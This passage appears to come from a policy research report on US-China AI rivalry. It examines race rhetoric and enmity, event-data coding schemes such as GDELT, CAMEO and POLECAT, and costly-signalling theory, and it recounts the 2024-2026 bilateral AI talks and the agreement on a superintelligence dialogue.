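Other writers doubt that China is racing to build AGI. In The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported finding no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI and no national target to reach it. They argue that the government mainly wants to spread AI through the economy, while the race to AGI is between American companies. Transformer adds that China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, and that the government has not tried to concentrate its computing power. The Chinese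 term for AGI also sounds more like "general-purpose AI". In March 2026 a new five-year plan did commit China to exploring paths to general AI, but in vague terms. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China still did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The evidence for a real contest mostly concerns chips, markets and political power, while the evidence against one concerns a race to build AGI first. China can compete hard for customers in Africa without believing that the first country to build AGI will dominate the world. The distinction matters for enmity because a government that expects the winner to take everything believes it has much more to lose from coming second.

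The critics rightly argue that race talk serves opponents of regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that told Californians a proposed law on safety testing would let China take the lead. Transformer also recounts how Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions of dollars from the American government in 2017, warning intelligence officers that China already had its own Manhattan Project for AGI. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. But a claim can be true even if the speaker profits from it, and the race argument is also used to support rules. Anthropic has cited it in favor of tighter export controls, and Democrats in Congress have argued that well-designed safeguards would help America lead.

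It is much harder to show that race talk is self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative becomes widely accepted. That would require Chinese leaders to change policy because of what Americans say, and there is little direct evidence of this. Transformer reports that a participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the Action Plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things difficult for Chinese advocates of safeguards. Abiri notes that Beijing dropped blanket licensing from its 2023 rules on generative AI, and that scholars link such leniency to competition. But the government kept its strict content rules, and he admits that outsiders have to guess at its motives.

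American actions probably matter more than American words. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a cycle in which American technology controls and Chinese retaliation each provoke harsher measures from the other side. The race talk and the chip controls arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. Framing may still influence American policymakers. LawAI's *AI is Like…* reviews cases in which the choice of analogy affected internet policy. In GovAI's experiment on the public, though, an article about staying ahead had little effect.

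### From race talk to enmity

American politicians who talk about beating China are usually addressing other Americans. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done in Washington. Politicians therefore have a reason to use such language whether or not they feel enmity. Suppose that 90% of officials with high enmity use race language in public, and that 70% of those with low enmity do too, because it helps win votes and budgets. An observer who starts with even odds and hears an official use it should raise the probability that the official has high enmity to only 56%.

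Private remarks are better evidence of what officials believe than public ones. In January 2025, reporters at the news site Axios wrote that senior Biden officials had told them in background conversations that every move aimed to keep China from winning in AI. The officials weren't addressing voters, so they had less reason to exaggerate, but they were still talking to journalists and had chip controls to defend.

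In China, censorship makes the number of articles nearly meaningless, because an analyst learns no more from a hundred newspapers repeating the official line than from one. The line is still worth knowing because it indicates how the leadership wants to appear. But it can change overnight for diplomatic reasons. The friendly *People's Daily* article of June 2026, for example, followed an agreement between the presidents. A count of hostile phrases would have fallen that month even if nobody in Beijing minded the prospect of an American victory any less than before.

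Comparing the two countries' counts is harder still. An English word list applied to translations partly measures the translators' habits, since one may write "race" where another writes "competition". A Chinese list that included *jingzheng* would pick up much ordinary business news, and one limited to *jingsai* would pick up school contests. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a call for AI *anquan* could be about foreign spies or about a system escaping human control. An analyst should compare each country's count only with its own earlier counts, using coders who read the original language.

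Race language can also express ambition without hostility. A government may badly want first place but still think second place is nearly as good, so its enmity is low. The phrase "we must win" doesn't show how much the speaker fears a disaster either, so two leaders could give the same speech and have very different levels of enmity.

A few speakers do compare a rival's victory with other dangers. The investor Marc Andreessen has written that the greatest single risk of AI is that China wins global dominance, although "greatest risk" may mean the most likely outcome rather than the worst. The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" is clearer, because anyone who means it literally prefers the disaster to the rival's victory and so has an enmity above 1. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept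 a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

A coding scheme for enmity could look only for passages like these. For each one, coders would record whether the speaker would rather let the rival win or risk disaster, how large a risk the speaker accepts, whether the speaker assumes the rival's system would be safe, and who the audience was. There may be too few such passages for a monthly index, but a few dozen would reveal more about enmity than thousands of mentions of a race.

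## Event data on US-China cooperation and conflict over technology

Event data are records of who did what to whom, drawn from news reports. They include speeches about winning the technology race, which politicians can give at almost no risk to themselves, and bans on chip sales, which lose American companies customers. Political scientists have collected such data since the 1970s, and the coding is now mostly done by machine. An analyst can use the data to track whether two governments are treating each other better or worse from month to month, but inferring enmity from this is much harder.

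### From a news sentence to a score

Suppose a newspaper reports that the United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese chipmaker on Monday. A program picks out the source of the action (the United States), its target (a Chinese company), the action and the date. It then matches the action to a code from a fixed list and looks up the code's value on a scale from hostile to cooperative. On the usual scale, imposing sanctions has a value of −8.

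The usual list of event categories is CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations). It has 20 broad categories, such as "make statement" and "protest", divided into more than 200 specific ones. *Generating Politically-Relevant Event Data* (2016) explains that each category is defined by a list of verb phrases, so a program can code a sentence by looking for those phrases. This works well enough for simple sentences, but Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *MDAF* that it misses many events when a dense passage describes several.

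A newer list, PLOVER, merges CAMEO's codes into 18 types of event and records the manner and context of each event separately. It also separates threats from the actions threatened. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of a man who announces a hunger strike against abuses by Algerian security forces. The announcement belongs under "threaten" and the strike itself under "protest". Similarly, a threat to cut off chip supplies is a different type of event from an order that cuts them off.

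The scores go back to Joshua Goldstein, who published values for an older list called WEIS in 1992. These values, listed in *Goldstein Scale for WEIS Data*, run from −10 for a military attack to 8.3 for military assistance. Philip Schrodt, one of CAMEO's designers, later wrote a rough equivalent for CAMEO. In *Draft 0.5B1 of a CAMEO scale*, he jokes that he did it the way Goldstein had, "in an ad hoc manner on a slow afternoon with a deadline approaching". He matched the codes that had exact equivalents, filled in the rest from there and adjusted some of the extreme values. Some acts ended up with quite different scores, such as halting negotiations, which scores −3.8 on Goldstein's scale and −6.5 on Schrodt's published *CAMEO Scale*.

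### GDELT, ICEWS and POLECAT

The largest collection is GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, which monitors news around the world and uses CAMEO codes. Pang counts 1,772,126 events between the US and China from January 1979 to April 2026 in *GDELT US-China Bilateral Events Database*. According to *Timeline*, by PKU Analytics Lab for Global Risk Politics, coverage is continuous only from 2013, so a rise in events before then may only reflect better coverage.

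ICEWS, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, grew out of research for the American government and also uses CAMEO. It was updated publicly and regularly from 2015 to 2023 (Schrodt, 2023). Its successor, POLECAT, uses PLOVER and takes its news from more than a thousand sources in seven languages (Scarborough, *POLECAT Documentation*).

POLECAT's software codes events without lists of verb phrases. *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (2023) describes the steps: find the events in a story, classify each one and its context, extract the words that name the people or organisations involved, identify them, and sort them into useful categories. The later steps often give incomplete results. *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026) started with 2.23 million POLECAT records from January 2018 to July 2024 and removed those that didn't involve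 at least two parties, which left about 556,000, or a quarter. The removed records can't show how one country treats another.

### What measures of US-China relations show

Several groups have built measures specifically for relations between states. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (Fan, Wo and Xiang, 2025) uses a language model with web search to list the major political events between every pair of countries in each year from 1950 to 2024, and to score them using CAMEO and Goldstein's scale. It divides each year's average score by 10 and combines it with previous years' scores, whose weight falls by 30% a year. The result ranges from −1 to 1. Scores for the same country pairs had a correlation of 0.88 between different language models and 0.93 between repeated runs of the same model.

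The model recorded seven US-China events for 2024. Three were meetings, including the resumption of military talks, and scored between 3.0 and 4.5. The other four were US tariffs (−6.5), two rounds of US sanctions (−7.0 each) and Chinese military drills around Taiwan (−8.0). The seven events average −2.4. The list is deliberately limited to exclude routine contact, but because it is so short, one more summit or sanction would noticeably change the year's average.

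Tsinghua University's series on China's relations with major powers uses a scale from −9 to 9 and its own table of event values. Each event moves the score up or down from its previous level. Declaring war is worth −9 and large-scale economic sanctions −2. Tighter controls on exports of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, are worth −0.3, while setting up a dialogue on political or security matters is worth 0.6. On these values, one new dialogue makes up for two new rounds of export controls. With Goldstein-type values, by contrast, one embargo (−8) cancels out two promises to cooperate (4 each).

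Newspaper indices measure tension without coding events. Rogers, Sun and Sun (2024), in *U.S.-China Tension*, track the share of articles in seven American newspapers that mention both countries, a contentious issue between them and a phrase indicating tension. Their index moves with what companies discuss on earnings calls, with presidents' State of the Union addresses and with the share of bills in Congress that they class as anti-China. It therefore measures American worry and provides little evidence of how the Chinese government sees the relationship.

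These measures broadly show that relations worsened from about 2018. Fan and colleagues find a fall of roughly 0.26 around that year's trade war, a typical variation for a pair of major economies. Rogers, Sun and Sun's index rose with the arrest of a Huawei executive in 2018, the trade disputes of 2018 and 2019, the quarrel over the origins of the coronavirus and the war in Ukraine. A GDELT-based index in The China Story's *China and the Quad countries* scores each direction separately and corrects for growth in media coverage. Both scores fell in 2017 and 2018, recovered somewhat in 2019 and reached their lowest point of the decade in 2020. China's score towards the United States fell further than the American score towards China and ended below zero.

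The larger Chinese fall doesn't show that China had the higher enmity. It could have been reacting to American tariffs.

The trend after 2020 is less clear. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, analysed how Chinese foreign ministry spokespeople talked about the United States and found a slight improvement in 2021, the first in six years. Most published analyses stop in 2024 or earlier, before the renewed trade war of 2025 and the much friendlier summit of September 2026. GDELT covers at least part of that period, but its raw averages also have problems.

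### Picking out technology

None of these series is about AI. An analyst can create an AI series by filtering events by actor, by topic or with a language model.

Filtering by a list of actors keeps only events that involve, say, Huawei, Nvidia or the US Commerce Department. This is simple, but it misses a deal on AI between the US and Chinese presidents, because neither is on the list. It also includes events with little connection to AI. For example, one of the 2024 sanctions in Fan and colleagues' table is the Commerce Department's addition of 42 Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. The stated reason was the firms' support for Russia's defence industry, though the sanction resembles those in the US-China dispute over chips.

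A topic filter keeps events from reports that mention AI or chips, but a report on a summit often covers unrelated subjects too. The Associated Press story *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026), for example, also discusses coal, tariffs, fentanyl ingredients and the Strait of Hormuz. A filter that works on whole articles would count a promise to buy coal as cooperation on AI, so the filter needs to work on individual sentences.

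Ma and colleagues' framework, MDAF, uses a language model to annotate each statement or action separately. They collected texts about China from government websites in the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), covering January 2009 to February 2025, and had 24,848 passages after cleaning. For each event in a passage, the model records who acted towards whom, then labels the policy area, the attitude, the stated motive and how far the policy has advanced, among other things. The policy areas include cyber security as well as science and technology.

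The attitude has five possible values: material cooperation, verbal cooperation, no clear position, verbal conflict and material conflict. The model answers a separate question about each one, then chooses a finer label within the category it has picked. To check the results, three doctoral students coded 356 passages by hand. Accuracy on attitude was 95.6%, but this is an average over the five labels and includes those the model correctly left off. The model got all five right for 85.4% of passages. When the broad category was right, the finer label was right 76.6% of the time, and both were right for only 65% of passages. The framework can therefore separate sanctions from complaints fairly well, but it is less reliable at distinguishing kinds of sanctions.

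The model identified all 37 test passages on science and technology, and about 90% of the passages it put in that category belonged there. It was less accurate at classifying motives. It reliably identified claims about threats, but when it attributed a policy to coordination with the country's own allies, it was right only a fifth of the time.

The British results show why cooperation and conflict need separate counts. Conflictual signals towards China became more frequent after 2019, while cooperative ones stayed surprisingly frequent. Signals on science and technology remained mostly positive, even as those on cyber security turned negative. In a single average, Britain would have appeared to drift towards neutrality. By contrast, American cooperative signals on trade and the economy fell sharply after 2017 as conflictual ones took over. Nearly half of the American texts from 2017 to 2024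 stated only an intention, with no policy yet under way.

### Scoring a month by hand

As a test, the table applies Schrodt's values to four events from the September 2026 summit in Washington, counting only American acts towards China. A fifth, hypothetical event shows how much depends on how an export control is coded.

| Event | CAMEO label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trump hosts Xi in Washington | Host a visit | 2.8 |
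| Agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents | Express intent to cooperate | 4.0 |
| AI dialogue planned for November | Express intent to meet or negotiate | 4.0 |
| Agreement to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications | Express intent to cooperate militarily | 5.2 |
| New controls on chip exports (hypothetical) | Impose embargo, boycott, or sanctions | −8.0 |

The scores add up to 8.0, so the average for the month is 1.6, which is mildly cooperative. The average for just the three events about AI and chips is 0.

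Now suppose the program counts every news report of the AI channel as a separate event. The French agency AFP's report ran in Uganda as New Vision's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026), in Pakistan as Geo News' *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026), and in India as The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Associated Press story on the ABC News site is a fourth report, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), from the South Korean agency Yonhap, is a fifth. With the channel counted five times and every other event once, the month's average rises from 1.6 to 2.7.

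Deleting copies of the same text would remove most of the AFP duplicates but would leave three agencies' separate accounts of one agreement. A better approach is to group reports about the same event first and then create one record per group. GDELT Cloud's *Event Coding* describes a service that works this way.

The export control is harder to code because no category quite fits it. The CAMEO codebook, in Parus Analytics' *Reduce Relations*, defines an embargo as stopping or restricting trade "as a form of protest or punishment". A government that restricts chips to protect its lead is arguably doing neither. A coder might instead choose "impose administrative sanctions" (−5.0) or the general code for reducing relations (−4.0), though the codebook reserves the general code for cases where the specific ones can't be told apart.

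| How the events are counted | All five events | AI and chips only |
|---|---|---|
| Each event once, control as an embargo | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| AI channel counted five times | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Control as administrative sanctions | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Control as reduced relations | 2.4 | 1.3 |

Narrowing the data to technology makes both problems worse, because with fewer events each mistake has a larger effect on the average. The score for the AI channel is just as debatable. If a coder treats the channel as a signed formal agreement (8.0) instead of an intention to cooperate, the technology average rises from 0 to 1.3 without any change to the export control. With only a handful of events a month, coding decisions like these could by themselves move a series on AI between neutral and friendly.

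### News volume and missing events

Heavy news coverage can lead event-coding software to record diplomacy that never happened. The most-reported US-China event in PKU Analytics Lab for Global Risk Politics' *Risk Analysis* is a "consult" event between Wuhan and Chicago on 30 January 2020, with 8,932 mentions. Several more appear on nearby dates. Health officials were then announcing coronavirus infections in Chicago linked to travel from Wuhan, so the software had apparently recorded a patient's journey as an official visit. GDELT gave the main event a friendly score of 2.8.

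Errors like this can distort an index. The Peking University lab calculates a monthly risk index by adding the number of material conflict events to half the number of verbal conflict events, dividing by the total number of events and multiplying by 100. A month with 10 material conflicts and 20 verbal ones among 100 events has an index of 20. If the software adds 100 visits that never happened, the index falls to 10, though relations between the two governments haven't changed.

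Real diplomacy can also raise a month's average score. *Event Types*, by the PKU Analytics Lab for Global Risk Politics, shows that consultations are among the most frequent American-Chinese events in GDELT. A month whose only event is an embargo averages −8. If officials also talk on the phone 20 times, at 1.0 a call, the average rises to 0.6. A crisis might well produce more phone calls than a quiet month, so the average could improve as relations become dangerous.

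The scores also don't reflect the size of an event. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, notes that GDELT gives a protest by 10 people the same score as one by 10,000. Cutting off one small Chinese laboratory would likewise score the same as cutting off the whole industry. Fan and colleagues use their language model to adjust scores for severity, which helps but makes each score harder to check.

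A scale designed for diplomacy and war has no obvious place for many of the acts that matter most in an AI race, such as releasing a powerful model for anyone to download or moving researchers onto a secret government project. GDELT Cloud has added codes for technology and nine other fields on the grounds that CAMEO covers only politics, and states that Goldstein's scale doesn't apply to the new codes. An analyst could use these codes to count technology events but would still have to decide how hostile each one is.

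Secret acts don't appear in event data until someone reports them. Theft of a model's weights or sabotage of a data centre might enter the data years late, or never. Event data will therefore tend to understate covert conflict, especially acts by the government that is best at keeping secrets.

### Hostile acts and hostile preferences

Even perfect event data wouldn't measure enmity, because governments with very different preferences can do the same thing. For example, an export control might raise America's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. If the winner's system has a 90% chance of being safe whoever wins, the control is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × e, or 0.09e, on the race model's scale, where e is the government's enmity. If lost sales and Chinese retaliation subtract 0.005, the government still gains from the control whenever its enmity is above about 0.06, which covers nearly the whole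 range from mild preference to dread.

Doubts about safety widen the range further. If the American government thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe but a Chinese one only 70%, the control is worth 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.7), or 0.02, even at zero enmity. A coder would record −8 in all of these cases.

Friendly acts are no easier to interpret. A channel for communicating about AI incidents makes a disaster less likely, so the US and China could both welcome one even if each still dreaded the other winning the AI race.

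A government's loss from a hostile act is more informative about its enmity than the act's score. If a government lost 0.05 instead of 0.005 by imposing the export control, its enmity would have to be above about 0.56, provided that it thought the two sides' systems were equally safe.

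## Costly signals, cheap signals and trust

A friendly act is evidence of good intentions only if a rival who planned to cheat would have been less likely to do it. Political scientists studying armies and missiles have worked out in some detail when that holds, and their theory also helps in judging how much weight to give an AI agreement or a shared safety test.

### How much trust cooperation needs

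The theory starts from the *assurance game*, which *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) used to study how wary states can reassure each other. Each of two players either cooperates, for instance by pausing a dangerous AI project, or defects by continuing it. A player gets R if both cooperate, T if only it defects, S if only the other defects, and P if both defect.

A trustworthy player prefers R to T, so it cooperates if it is confident enough that the other will. An untrustworthy player prefers T to R and always does better by defecting. Each player knows its own type but not the other's. A player's trust, t, is the probability it assigns to the other being trustworthy.

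Suppose a trustworthy rival would cooperate and an untrustworthy one would defect. A trustworthy player then expects tR + (1 − t)S from cooperating and tT + (1 − t)P from defecting, so cooperation pays when

t ≥ (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S)).

Here R − T is the gain from cooperating with a trustworthy rival, and P − S is the loss from cooperating with a cheat. With R = 1, T = 0.8, P = 0.4 and S = 0, the threshold is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. A government with these payoffs would keep a pause honestly, but it would refuse to start one if it thought there was only a 60% chance that its rival was equally honest.

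### How an act changes trust

Suppose the government's trust is 0.4, well short of the threshold, and the rival then does something that 80% of trustworthy rivals and 20% of untrustworthy ones would do. Of 100 such rivals, 32 of the 40 trustworthy ones and 12 of the 60 untrustworthy ones would act this way. By Bayes' rule, trust rises to 32/44, or 0.73, which is enough for cooperation.

A cheap signal changes trust much less than a costly one. If 90% of trustworthy rivals and 85% of untrustworthy ones would make a friendly speech, the speech raises trust only from 0.40 to 0.41. Silence would be more informative, because it would lower trust to 0.31.

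To raise trust from 0.4 to 0.67, an act must be three times as likely from a trustworthy rival as from an untrustworthy one. It would take 20 friendly speeches to have the same effect if each were independent evidence, but speeches by the same government are not independent.

Nobody has measured these percentages for any real act, and a small change in them can change the answer. If 27% of untrustworthy rivals would imitate the costly signal, rather than 20%, trust no longer reaches the threshold.

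### Starting with smaller stakes

In Kydd's theory, reassurance works when trustworthy players will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. In the two-round version that Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, first-round payoffs are α times second-round payoffs. Both types lose equally if the other side exploits them. But only an untrustworthy player gives something up by not exploiting the other side, so at some stakes it will defect while a trustworthy player cooperates.

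With the payoffs above, if an untrustworthy player gets 1 for exploiting its rival and 0.8 for mutual cooperation, and trust is 0.4, cooperating in the first round shows that a player is trustworthy only when α is between 0.75 and 1.5. When α is lower, the first round matters less, and an untrustworthy player also cooperates in it to set up a more valuable betrayal later. When α is higher, the first round matters so much that a trustworthy player won't risk cooperating.

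Kydd found that suitable stakes exist however little the players trust each other. But at a trust level of 0.1, they range only from about 0.16 to 0.18, and real negotiators could hardly set stakes that precisely. Kydd's main historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev, who pulled back from Europe in ways that an expansionist Soviet leader would probably have avoided.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played for small sums. Each player learned their own type and whether their partner had a one-third, one-half or two-thirds chance of being trustworthy. Costlier cooperation was indeed better evidence of trustworthiness. Trustworthy players made up less than 60% of first-round cooperators at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, and cooperation raised players' trust more when the stakes were higher.

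The players still cooperated much less than the theory predicts. Even with a two-thirds chance of a trustworthy partner, pairs of trustworthy players both cooperated in the second round at most 54% of the time. When the chance was one-third and the stakes were middling, such pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time. Some players were too pessimistic. Among trustworthy players in games where it made sense to cooperate first, those who defected guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that officials may reason better than students, but officials also have to interpret much more ambiguous acts.

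### Four ways to pay for a signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a message costly. She can *tie her hands* by creating a cost she bears only if she breaks her word, such as anger from voters who heard the promise. Or she can *sink costs* by spending money up front that she can't recover, for example to mobilise troops. Tying hands changes what she will later want to do, while sinking costs only reveals what she already wants. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who applied it to American threats in the 1950s.

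Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) separates two questions that this distinction combines: when the sender incurs the cost, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. The possible answers combine to give four kinds of signal, which CSET applied to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

| Kind | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
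| Tying hands | Later | Avoids the cost | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Building facilities for testing AI |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Continuing verification, or accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Recovers some of the cost | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

A developer pays for interpretability research up front. If it then deploys its models carefully, as promised, it recovers some of the money because the research helps its engineers find faults faster.

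Real acts often combine several kinds of costly signal. A government that installs chip-tracking equipment takes on a sunk cost when it buys the equipment and a yearly cost to run it. If it announces the scheme in public, it also ties its hands.

CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down. This definition fits tied hands well but not sunk costs, which are the same whether or not the sender keeps its word. Expense alone doesn't make an act informative. A testing facility that costs $100 million is weak evidence of trustworthiness if an untrustworthy government would build it too.

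In December 2017 Quek ran experiments with 1,707 American adults, who read that one country had threatened another over a piece of territory. The threat carried one of four kinds of cost to the sender, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Reducible costs made the threat more believable at both 2 and 10, while the other three kinds did so only at 10. If people judge promises as they judge threats, which Quek didn't test, small safety gestures may not make a promise more believable.

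### When the prize is very large

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest argue that sunk and installment costs are poorly suited to this. Suppose a restrained US government values reaching such a system unopposed at 3, and an aggressive one, which would use the system to crush its rivals, values that at 10. Both want to avoid a preventive attack while they are building it. The restrained government would give up as much as 3 to make a reassuring gesture, but the aggressive one would give up as much as 10, so it can always imitate the gesture.

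Tying hands could work, but the penalty for breaking the promise would have to exceed 7, the aggressive government's extra gain from domination. Patell and Guest doubt that public disapproval would come close. Voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country could ignore foreign complaints. They are more hopeful about reducible costs, such as assets America would place in escrow and lose if it broke its word, though nobody has tried this at the necessary scale.

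In the two-round game, the problem is that α is tiny. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world, almost everything the two sides can cooperate on today is trivial by comparison, so a side that plans to cheat later will cooperate on all of it.

The problem is less severe if adversaries doubt that AI will give anyone such dominance, or that America would abuse it. Patell and Guest point out that America then needs only to raise their confidence enough to make a preventive attack unattractive, and that several weak measures together might achieve this.

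### Questions to ask about a cooperative act

For any agreement, visit, pledge or shared test, an analyst can ask:

- What did it cost the sender, after subtracting what the sender gained?
- Would an untrustworthy rival have done the same?
- Can the other side check it?
- Can the sender undo it, and how quickly?

An untrustworthy rival's likely behaviour goes into Bayes' rule, and the other answers help to estimate it. Suppose, in the earlier example, that nobody can check whether a rival has carried out the costly act, and that half of the untrustworthy rivals who wouldn't do it would pretend to. The share of untrustworthy rivals who appear to have done it then rises from 20% to 60%, and trust reaches only 0.47 instead of 0.73.

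A country's promise not to build something is especially hard to verify. Patell and Guest note that an adversary would have to verify that America has no secret AI systems, and that its known systems either lack dangerous abilities or would refuse to use them. Even if a model is trained to refuse, anyone with access to its weights can cheaply remove the refusals.

Trust in a promise that is easy to undo also depends on who will be in charge later. Suppose trust has reached 0.73, but there is a 25% chance that an untrustworthy government will replace a trustworthy one before the decisive moment. Trust in the government at that moment is then about 0.55, which is below the threshold again. Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy can help, since each renewed assurance is some evidence that intentions haven't changed.

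### How signals go wrong

Observers can misread even a costly signal. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that AI makes this more likely, because a developer can cheaply adapt a general-purpose civilian model to military uses. A rival may therefore mistake a large civilian project for a weapons programme. Signals are also harder to read when a government promises restraint while its companies boast of overtaking everyone. CSET recommends that officials practise sending costly signals in simulated crises and discuss them with rival countries beforehand.

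A sender may have reasons for sending a costly signal that have nothing to do with being trustworthy. A company might publish its safety tests for the publicity, or because its lawyers expect the tests to limit its liability in court. If those benefits outweigh the expense, trustworthy and untrustworthy companies will both publish, so publication should barely change how much a competitor trusts the company. The tests may still be useful, because they can reduce competitors' doubts about the safety of the company's system.

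A signal that reassures one audience can also provoke another. American promotion of "democratic AI", built around human rights and privacy, shows commitment to those values, but CSET warns that it may alienate partners who don't share them and expose Washington to charges of hypocrisy. *Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (Kydd, 2001) describes how meeting NATO's demanding entry standards helped Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic show that they were committed to cooperation, but the enlargement damaged trust between NATO and Russia. An AI safety pact among American allies could similarly reassure its members and alarm China.

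### What a signal can show about enmity

A costly signal, such as allowing inspections of a pause, mainly affects trust, or what the receiver expects the sender to do. It changes the receiver's enmity only if it also changes how bad the sender's victory would be, as a binding promise to share medical advances would. Patell and Guest make a similar distinction about diplomacy, which can provide evidence of American intentions and also draw attention to benefits that other countries would share.

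Greater enmity raises the level of trust a player needs, because being exploited means that the rival wins. Suppose the rival's victory becomes worse for the player by 0.4. S falls from 0 to −0.4, and if each side has an even chance of winning an open race, P falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.75, so the costly signal that raised trust to 0.73 is no longer enough. If a promise instead makes the rival's victory better for the player by 0.2, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.60. An act then needs to be only 2.25 times as likely, rather than three times, to come from a trustworthy rival as from an untrustworthy one.

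Cooperation reveals little about the sender's enmity if it also protects the sender, as a mutual pause does. Help that improves the rival's chances reveals more. Suppose a company shares a safety technique that also speeds up a competitor's research, raising the competitor's chance of winning by 5 percentage points and lowering the company's own by the same amount. If both companies' systems would almost certainly be safe, the company loses about 0.05e, where e is its enmity. If its only expected benefit is a reduction in the risk of disaster worth 0.01, sharing makes sense only when e is below 0.2.

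## What the US and Chinese governments have agreed and done on AI

The United States and China have held official talks on AI, on and off, since 2024. They have agreed that people should control nuclear weapons, set up an AI dialogue and promised to create a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Over the same period, the US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced chips, and China has restricted exports of minerals that American industry needs. Most of the friendly acts required little sacrifice, so they are weak evidence of trustworthiness and even weaker evidence of low enmity.

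### From Geneva to Washington

Officials from the two countries first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. In their separate accounts of the meeting, American officials mentioned China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments, and an American official had publicly urged China to follow them in May 2024.

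Official AI talks then stopped until September 2026. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to restart them when they met in Beijing in May 2026. American officials hoped for at least one round devoted to AI before Xi's return visit in September. They also wanted a joint working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate. Instead, after many delays, AI became one item in trade negotiations between the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng.

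Bessent and He met in New York on 20 September. Bessent called the talks "very successful" (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). The Chinese side called them "candid, in-depth and constructive" (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Bessent told reporters that the two countries had established an AI dialogue. Bessent also said the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

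Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published the results the next day. In a fact sheet quoted in Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), had the same two items but called the technology AI.

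The difference in names is probably cosmetic. Trump wants American documents to use "SI" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The difference could still matter later if one government decided that an incident with an ordinary model didn't involve superintelligence.

Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). Trump said he did so to preserve American leadership.

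### From Washington to Shenzhen

On 10 November, two members of Trump's cabinet gave rather different impressions of the dialogue. Bessent said in a New York speech that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that there had been technical-level conversations but that he had nothing to announce. He called the matter "a work in progress" and expected each government to act in its own interest, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

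Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and favoured at least "minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation of the technology (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)).

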